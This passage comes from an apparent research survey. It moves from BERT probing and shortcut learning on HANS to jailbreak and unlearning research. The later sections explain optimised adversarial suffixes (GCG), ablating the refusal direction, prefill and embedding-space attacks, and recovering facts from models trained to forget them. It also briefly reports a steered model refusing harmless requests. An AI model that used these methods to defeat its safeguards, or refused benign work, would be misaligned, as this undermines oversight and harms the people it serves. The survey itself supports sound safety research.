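They conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The balanced test supports this for the fine-tuned classifier, which was trained on only 1,210 questions. It doesn't measure what the pretrained model contains about search engines or monopolies, because training did little to make the classifier use such knowledge, if it had any.

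### Grammatical structure in BERT's representations

Probing studies from the same year seemed to suggest the opposite. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees in BERT's vectors. The trees they used link each word to the word it depends on. In "The doctor near the actor danced", "danced" is linked to "doctor", "doctor" to "near", and "near" to "actor". The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "doctor" is one link from "danced" and "actor" is three, even though "actor" is right next to "danced" in the sentence. A model that used these distances could tell that the doctor danced.

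The probe is a matrix B that transforms every representation. It predicts the distance between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning trained B to minimize the average difference between these predictions and the true tree distances over all pairs of words in each sentence. For each new sentence, they linked the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many links were correct.

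| Source of the vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| No vectors: each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| Recurrent layer with random weights, on top of ELMo's word embeddings | 59.8% |
| BERT-Base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-Large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The random layer is a control because it mixes information between words without any training. The gap of more than 20 points suggests that the structure comes from training BERT and not just from training the probe. Reducing the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions worked as well as keeping all 1,024 dimensions of BERT-Large, so the structure occupies a small part of the representation.

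This result does not cover everything HANS requires. In "The doctor saw the lawyer", both nouns are one step from "saw", and swapping them leaves all the distances unchanged. The probe could therefore predict every distance correctly without any information about which noun is the subject. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that fills part of this gap, which recovered semantic roles (who did what to whom) from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

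The probe may also have relied partly on meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested syntactic probes on grammatical sentences made of invented words, so the probes could rely only on grammar. With one kind of probe, the share of correct links between words fell by 15.4 points on average across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With another, BERT's advantage over a baseline shrank by about half. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also examines how far probes of newer models depend on surface factors, such as the number of words between two linked words.

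Even with these reservations, the probing results are compatible with BERT's failure on HANS. The probes used BERT before fine-tuning, whereas HANS tests a classifier fine-tuned on MNLI. Pretraining rewards BERT for tracking grammar because the missing words it predicts often depend on grammar, but MNLI rarely rewards this. Fine-tuning only has to give BERT's final classification vector information that reduces errors on MNLI, and word overlap does that well. Grammatical structure could therefore be decodable from the representations without the classifier using it.

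### Adding a few hundred examples

It was also possible that BERT's representations lacked the grammar that HANS tests. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations:

- **Representational inadequacy:** BERT's pretrained representations lack the necessary grammatical information. Fine-tuning would then have to teach each construction from scratch, with many examples and little benefit to other constructions.
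- **Missed connection:** BERT has the information, but MNLI contains too few examples that show how it bears on entailment. A small number of examples of one construction should then be enough to improve others.

They made new training pairs by transforming sentences from MNLI. In the most effective method, they used a sentence such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" as the premise, swapped its subject and object to make the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair "neutral". They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI plus 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs. The largest set was less than half a percent of the training data. The results below are for pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, and the baseline is the average of 100 ordinary fine-tuning runs.

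| Rule-breaking pairs | MNLI only | With inverted pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 28% | 73% |
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clauses ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 33% | 83% |
| Passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 1% | 13% |

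BERT got only 53% of the swapped sentences right with 101 added pairs, but all of them right with 405. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

The improvement on prepositional phrases and relative clauses is the main evidence for a missed connection, because the added pairs did not teach those constructions. A control experiment helps to rule out the simpler explanation that BERT only learned to disregard word overlap when the order is scrambled. Min and colleagues added pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels, which could have taught this, but these pairs brought no improvement.

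The rise from 28% to 73% exaggerates the gain. BERT also became less accurate on entailed pairs, where the overlap rule gives the right answer, and Min and colleagues report that its accuracy ended up similar on entailed and non-entailed pairs. If it was about 73% on each, the overall average rose from 62% to 73%. Some of the improvement therefore came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often in general. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a general shift toward that answer would also have improved accuracy on passives.

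BERT's representation of passives may be inadequate, as Min and colleagues suggest. Adding passive sentences to the training data didn't help and left accuracy on the passive pairs at 1%. But the experiment measured only the classifier's answers. Researchers would need to probe BERT for who did what in passive sentences to learn whether it lacks the information or needs a different kind of example to use it.

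### One hundred runs from the same pretrained model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, provide separate evidence that BERT does not simply lack grammatical knowledge. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's initial random weights and the order of the training examples. The resulting models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on HANS varied widely.

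| Rule-breaking pairs | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |

All the runs started from the same pretrained representations, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the spread. Without any added examples, some runs relied considerably on the distinction between subject and object, while others did not use it. Passives were again the exception, with every run scoring close to zero.

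Because of this spread, a single run is also weak evidence about a type of model. The original HANS score of 16% on lexical overlap came from one run and was well below the average of 28%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the 100 models, which found that the better and worse ones lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where error on the training task is low, and error is higher between basins. MNLI therefore has at least two kinds of solution that look equally good during training, and small chance differences determine which one a run finds.

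### When fine-tuning picks up a decodable feature

Lovering and colleagues tried to predict which feature a model will adopt when a sound feature and a shortcut both fit most of the training data. They proposed that the choice depends on how easily each feature can be extracted from the representations and how many training examples show the shortcut failing.

They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL). This is the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs and trains a classifier on the labels received so far. If the classifier learns the feature from a few examples, it predicts most of the remaining labels and the total is small. A probe's final accuracy misses this difference, since two features can both reach 99% when one takes far more data to learn. For a shortcut s and a sound feature t, the relative extractability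 is

MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A higher value means that the sound feature is easier to extract compared with the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the sound feature was whether it contained a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network learned to ignore the shortcut after seeing it fail in 0.1% of the training examples. When the sound feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. They then trained BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and a recurrent network to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. Extractability and the number of counterexamples again predicted which feature the models used.

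This account fits the results on HANS. MNLI's 261 exceptions to the overlap rule are only 0.07% of its 392,702 training examples, and adding the 1,215 inverted pairs raises the share to about 0.4%. If BERT's representations make word overlap somewhat easier to extract than grammatical roles, that increase could be enough for BERT to start using those roles. The evidence is still a correlation. In a summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues note that they had not shown that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. They suggest training a model on parsing first to see whether it then uses grammar more readily.

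### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as psychologists already do to infants and animals. Infants drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropped toys reflect poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity.

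Firestone's examples come mainly from image recognition, and one closely resembles the experiment with inverted sentences. Given a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, many image classifiers labeled it "elephant". When researchers trained them on pictures whose texture didn't match the object, the classifiers began to classify by shape. They had been able to learn shapes all along, but their original training hadn't required it.

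One objection is that the distinction can excuse any failure, since a defender can always blame some obstacle rather than a lack of competence. Firestone answers that researchers can identify the obstacle, remove it and test again. Chimpanzees cannot speak, perhaps only because of their vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which makes a real lack of competence more likely. Similarly, some image networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Differences in eyesight or in the available answers could not explain that gap.

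This answer is harder to apply to a classifier like BERT, because removing the obstacle requires more training, which can also create the missing competence. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built from HANS's own templates, and its accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. BERT could have achieved this by connecting existing knowledge to the task or by memorising thirty templates. When they left some templates out of the training data, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. For example, its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the only passives left in the added data were not entailed.

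Training on a few hundred examples of one construction is a better test, because it also improves performance on constructions that those examples did not teach. By Firestone's standard, BERT's failure with swapped subjects and objects was mostly one of performance, while its failure with passives may be one of competence. The verdict also depends on the system, because pretrained BERT may encode who saw whom while a classifier built from it cannot use that information to judge entailment.

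### Newer results and larger models

BERT still fails on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on pairs that break the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent rules. Among the training methods it tested that preserved accuracy on entailed pairs, the best raised these figures to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%.

Published HANS scores come largely from models fine-tuned on MNLI, so they are less direct evidence about current large models. People usually prompt these models without fine-tuning them on an entailment dataset, which removes one source of the shortcut. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that the explanation based on extractability does not transfer easily to this setting either.

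*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested large models on entailment pairs with the nouns removed, so the sentences no longer specified who did what to whom.

| Model | Accuracy on intact MNLI pairs | Share of above-chance performance kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% |

The models must have got many of these answers from the remaining words or from having seen MNLI during training. A negation or a pair of opposite verbs can be good evidence of a contradiction even when the nouns are missing, so using the remaining words is not always a mistake.

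*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large models tended to be less accurate on entailment datasets whose premises and hypotheses shared less wording. Reliance on overlap would produce this result, but those datasets also tended to have longer sentences, which could be harder for other reasons. Neither comparison keeps the words the same while changing the grammatical relations between them, so neither can show whether a current model would still confuse the doctor with the lawyer.

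## Optimised suffixes and the internal signals behind refusal

A chat model learns to refuse after its initial training on next-token prediction. Developers either fine-tune it on examples of suitable answers, including refusals, or train it to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. Its refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This training changes how the model responds to a harmful request but does not erase the knowledge needed to answer it, so an attacker only has to prevent the refusal.

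### Refusal as a search problem

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by searching for a suffix to put after the request. They looked for one that made the model more likely to begin with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, because a model that has begun this way will usually go on to answer. The restatement matters because a suffix that changed the subject, for example by asking for a joke, could also make "Sure" more likely. They did not target a particular harmful text because most requests have many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one text would work for only one request.

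If x is the request, s the suffix and y₁ to y_H the tokens of the desired opening, the search minimises

L(s) = −Σ log p(yₖ | x, s, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Suppose the opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.9 and 0.8. The loss is 4.61 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 4.94, almost all of it from the first token. Raising that token's probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 1.02. In a case like this, the search mostly has to change how the answer begins.

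The search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), extends HotFlip's use of gradients to choose token swaps. Like the search for universal triggers, it uses the gradient to choose which replacements to test, but it considers every position in the suffix at each step and keeps the single best swap. Summing the loss over several requests makes the suffix more universal, and summing it over several models helps it transfer to other models.

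AutoPrompt is similar to GCG but considers only one position per step. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of model runs and 25 requests to train on, then tested the suffixes on 100 new requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%. On Vicuna-7B, both succeeded on 98%.

### Transfer in 2023 and since

Zou and colleagues also tried suffixes built on small open models against commercial ones, using 388 requests.

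| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures in the last column are closest to those usually quoted, though the paper's text gives slightly higher ones for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They overstate the strength of any one suffix because each request gets four attempts. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight answers per attempt, so each request had up to 32 chances. They suggest that the suffixes worked better on the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the models used to build the suffixes, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

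Transfer to later closed models has been much weaker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) built GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B and reused them on other models. The suffixes succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 25% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family. The test covered only 20 pairs of tasks, and newer versions have since replaced the closed models it used. It measured whether models followed commands hidden in their data, so it is indirect evidence about refusal.

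Many open models remain vulnerable. *SALSA* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for its suffixes on recently aligned open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

### Refusal as a direction

Researchers can study what a suffix changes inside a model if they first find an internal signal that accompanies refusal. One simple method takes the average representation of harmful requests and subtracts the average representation of harmless ones:

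r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

The result is a direction in representation space. In this invented example, each representation has only two entries.

| Request | Representation | Component along r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (5, 2) | 4.6 |
| Harmful B | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Harmless A | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| Harmless B | (2, −2) | −0.4 |

The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so r is (3, 4), with length 5. The component of h along r is h·r/5. Adding r to Harmless B gives (5, 2), the representation of Harmful A. Removing the component along r from Harmful A gives (2.24, −1.68), whose component along r is zero.

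Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Chat models receive each request inside a template whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction for each of these tokens at each layer. For each model, they kept the candidate that best prevented refusal when removed and best caused it when added, as long as it changed little else.

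The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. With the direction removed at every layer and position, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics fell by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because models refuse to discuss similar subjects.

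Llama 2 fits the single-direction account less well, because it could evidently still refuse with the direction removed when it had its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). With that prompt, removing the direction produced harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of requests, depending on the model's size, compared with 61% to 80% without the prompt.

### How a suffix weakens the refusal signal

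Arditi and colleagues then examined one GCG suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the representation of the last token before the answer. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with random suffixes, but the GCG suffix reduced it almost to the level of harmless requests.

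They traced part of this fall to the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful request, but when the suffix was added, they attended mostly to it and contributed much less to the direction. The researchers acknowledge that testing one suffix on one small model cannot establish how suffixes work in general.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the mechanism on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each using a single request, and measured a suffix's universality as the share of 741 harmful requests on which it succeeded. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

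The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking it from the template's closing tokens made nearly every attack fail, while blocking it from the answer's tokens did so only occasionally. With the closing tokens blocked, the attacks still failed when the answer was forced to begin with "Sure", so the suffix does more than produce a compliant first word. The researchers also copied the attention outputs at the closing tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, which made most of the failed attacks succeed.

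By contrast, in Kukreja and colleagues' experiments on distracting sentences, blocking direct attention to the distractor recovered little of the lost support for the right answer. The position of the added text probably explains much of the difference, since their distractor came first, whereas only the closing tokens come between a suffix and the answer.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much the suffix contributes at the last closing token. In each layer, the attention output y at that token is a sum of contributions from all the tokens it attends to. If y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, the group's dominance is

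D(T) = (y_T · y) / ‖y‖²

The dominance scores of all groups add up to one. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1) and the request contributes (0, 1), so y is (4, 2). The suffix's dominance is 18/20 = 0.9 and the request's is 0.1. Unlike an attention weight, this score accounts for the size and direction of what each token contributes.

Across 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much in the upper half of the layers as other added text, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten prompts that press the model to comply. In successful attacks, the request's contribution was heavily suppressed.

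More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance at layer 20 was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means that both measures rank the suffixes in the same order. The trend persisted when the researchers calculated dominance only from attacks that the model had refused, so it was not simply a result of attacks succeeding. The correlation is moderate, so other properties of the suffixes must account for much of the variation in universality.

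Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened dominance to test whether it causes the attacks to succeed. They found the largest 1% of attention scores from the closing tokens to the user's message and reduced the corresponding contributions to a tenth of their size. They did not need to identify which tokens belonged to a suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MMLU score (general knowledge) |
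|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

This is causal evidence that a small amount of strong attention to the user's message sustains most of these attacks. It is weaker evidence that weakening that attention would work as a defence, because the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models. An attacker who searched with the attention weakened might find suffixes that work differently.

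### One refusal direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradients, rather than averages of representations, to search for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. Directions throughout these cones affected refusal.

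Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, another direction perpendicular to it sometimes became weaker in later layers. They therefore added a stricter requirement that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this requirement and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together disabled refusal more often, which would be unlikely if they were all versions of one signal.

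A direction found by optimisation might affect refusal without being part of the model's normal processing. To check whether text could influence one of the new directions, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes with the added objective of suppressing it. The suffixes greatly weakened the direction and succeeded 36% of the time. They were also optimised to elicit a compliant opening, so weakening the direction may not be why they worked.

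In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so the refusal directions differ but overlap considerably. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because most of the directions were calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless requests.

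Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the strength of the added direction increased, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed more in the style of refusal, with some producing statements about policy and others producing requests for clarification.

Removing the direction for safety refusals, by contrast, almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Arditi and colleagues' direction therefore strongly controls safety refusals in the models they tested, but it does not represent everything that can lead a model to refuse.

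### Does the model still register the harm?

Arditi and colleagues derived their direction from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture, as the researchers note. Klein's restaurant reviews posed the same problem, because opinions of the food and the service usually agreed.

To tell these possibilities apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that models answered without any attack and harmless requests that they refused. They compared the models' internal representations of these requests with those of ordinary cases at two positions. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered resembled harmful requests that it refused. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer,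 they resembled harmless requests that it answered. Harmfulness therefore appeared to determine the grouping at the first position, and whether the model would refuse or answer appeared to determine it at the second.

The corresponding directions also differ, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues. However, adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not show that the two directions have different meanings.

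The researchers therefore followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request but the refusal direction did not.

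A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words associated with refusal. This weakens part of their conclusion. If the direction favours the word "No", the model could answer "No" about the cake regardless of whether it judged the request harmful. In one of their examples, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which fits this explanation. The experiment clearly shows that the two directions have different effects, but it does not show that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged.

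Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was generally low for requests altered to get past refusal, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some types of attack. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector based on this signal in Qwen2 detected 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. In these cases, the model complied even though harmfulness could be decoded from its representations.

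Other attacks do weaken the harmfulness signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that the most effective attacks it tested substantially reduced it, although the effect varied with the type of attack. *HARC* (2026) measured both signals and found three patterns:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play prompt | Intact | Suppressed |
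| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A low harmfulness signal is ambiguous for an attack like PAIR, because rewriting a request can make it less harmful as well as disguise it. The low signal would then be partly correct. PAIR also succeeded while the refusal signal was active, so the refusal signal alone does not determine whether a model complies. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again while the model was writing its answer, but too late to make it refuse.

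Prefilled answers provide a simpler test because they leave the request unchanged. An attacker with enough control over the model writes the first words of its answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets it continue. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this attack in four small open models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a prefilled opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A linear probe on the last token before the answer gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model then answered, and 0.055 to harmless requests. Across the four models, the scores for answered harmful requests were between 0.91 and 0.98.

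Kwon points out that the attack could not have changed these scores, because the prefilled words come after the token that the probe reads. The scores are still informative, because the models complied with requests that they had represented as clearly harmful. However, the probe's scores depend partly on wording, averaging 0.97 for harmful requests phrased like those in its training data but only 0.49 for unsafe requests from another dataset.

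The harm signal also had some influence on behaviour. With a weakened prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 requests, and it was more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores. Kwon then added the harm direction to the model's representations at layer 12 while it generated its answer. This restored refusal for 42% of new requests, compared with 13% for a random vector of the same length. In a related test, adding the harm direction only during the first half of the answer worked as well as adding it throughout, while adding it only during the second half restored 6% of refusals.

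The prefilled words could work by switching off a safety mechanism, or because language models tend to continue a text as it began. To compare these explanations, Kwon tested a base model with no safety training. Blocking early attention to the prefilled words reduced its harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. The prefilled words therefore have a strong effect even without refusal training to overcome. In the chat models, the ordinary tendency to continue a compliant opening seems to outweigh a harm signal that can be decoded and that the models use to some extent.

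## Recovering facts that a model was trained to forget

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so some researchers have tried to delete the knowledge itself. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers might use it to remove copyrighted books, personal data or dangerous information. Attacks can test whether the knowledge is gone, because the experimenter knows which facts the model contained before unlearning. If an attack recovers one of those facts without supplying it, the fact must have remained in the model in some form.

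### Making a model forget Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for pretraining the model.

The obvious way to make a model forget the Harry Potter books is to train on them with the loss reversed, which penalises the model for predicting the next word correctly. On a sentence such as "Hello. My name is Harry", this mostly makes the model worse at predicting the phrase "my name is". It also tends to replace one correct answer with another. If "Ron" becomes less likely after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model predicts "Hermione" instead.

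Eldan and Russinovich instead looked for the word that a model would have predicted if it had never read the books. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model processed the books with these substitutions, giving a vector of logits v for each next word. A copy of the model, trained further on the books, processed the original text and gave logits r. Words that the copy favoured more strongly were probably specific to the books, so the researchers lowered their scores:

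v_generic = v − α · max(0, r − v)

The researchers set α to 5. Suppose that after "Harry Potter studies", v is 4 for "magic" and 3 for "art", while r is 6 for "magic" and 2 for "art". The new score for "magic" is 4 − 5 × (6 − 4) = −6, and "art" stays at 3, so "art" becomes the label. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict these labels from the unaltered text of the books.

The resulting model generated "a talking cat and a dragon" as Harry's two best friends. Its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and it lost at most 2.6 points on any of seven general tests. A few leaks remained, such as Hogwarts appearing in its answer to a request for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich warned that their prompts might miss knowledge that a determined attacker could find, and they released the model so that others could try.

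*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model trained to forget facts about Harry Potter readily gave them when asked in Russian. Switching languages required no optimisation and was enough to get around the unlearning, which had changed how the model responded to English prompts.

### Attacks on the embeddings

An embedding-space attack bypasses the vocabulary. The attacker adds vectors of their own to the embeddings of a question and adjusts them until the model gives the desired kind of response. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used the same kind of loss as GCG, the search for suffixes that override refusals. The loss L(u) falls as the attacker's vectors u make a chosen opening more likely, and the attack lowers it by repeating the step

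u ← u − η · sign(∇L(u))

where η is a small step size. GCG can use the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, but u can take any value, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly and adjust every vector at once. Schwinn and colleagues also put no limit on how far the vectors could move. When they used the attack against refusals, it took nine steps on average to produce a compliant opening, about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks that choose tokens.

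The attack requires the model's weights, both to compute the gradient and to insert the vectors. (Some developers add similar perturbations during training to make models more robust.)

Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 short-answer questions about Harry Potter and used them to test the model that Eldan and Russinovich had released. The attack aimed to make the model begin each response with an affirmative phrase that did not contain the answer.

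| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer per question | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one answer per question | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question, no attack | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack combined with sampling | 38.2% |

The attack's apparent recovery of nearly everything rests on an uneven comparison. A question counted as recovered if any of the attacked model's responses, including some from intermediate layers, contained the right answer, whereas the original model had only one try. This is why the last row exceeds the original model's score. Sampling without any attack did almost as well as the best attack, so the table is better evidence that the unlearning was shallow than that embedding attacks are especially good at undoing it.

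### Could the attack supply the answer itself?

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that an optimiser free to set thousands of numbers in the input can write the answer there instead of retrieving it from the model. They used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional writers, and optimised input vectors until the model produced the exact answer. They compared models that had never seen TOFU, models fine-tuned on it, and models that had then unlearned it by one of seven methods.

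For Llama 2, the attack needed an average of 3.07 added vectors on the model never trained on the facts, 2.95 on the model trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 on the models trained to forget them. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the attack could not distinguish a model trained to forget the facts from one never trained on them.

Chen and colleagues also made models output strings of random characters, which could not have been in the training data. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. This is less surprising given the size of a vector. A single embedding in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, and 150 characters drawn from a set of 94 contain about 983 bits.

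These results show that attacks that optimise towards the answer cannot be used to test unlearning. The objection applies less to Schwinn and colleagues' attack, because its targets did not contain the answers. In a further experiment, they optimised one set of vectors on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, and it recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest. The vectors could have made the model answer confidently or talk about wizards, but they could not have contained those answers.

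Some of the answers could still be lucky guesses, since the model had many attempts. The remaining control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the facts. Such a model is hard to find for Harry Potter, which is all over the internet, but easy to find for the invented authors in TOFU. Schwinn and colleagues attacked models that had unlearned part of TOFU, and raised the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a comparison with a model that never learned those facts, it is unclear how much of the increase came from recovered facts and how much from answers in the right style.

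### Reading deleted facts from intermediate layers

An attacker can also look for a fact in the model's hidden states without optimising anything. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) deleted single facts from the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J by editing a few of its feed-forward weights. They used only facts that GPT-J had known and that had one-token answers, such as "Spain". After the edit, the model answered the question about the deleted fact with a meaningless word.

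To read the hidden states, they used a technique called the logit lens. A transformer normally multiplies its last representation by an output matrix U to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier layer ℓ:

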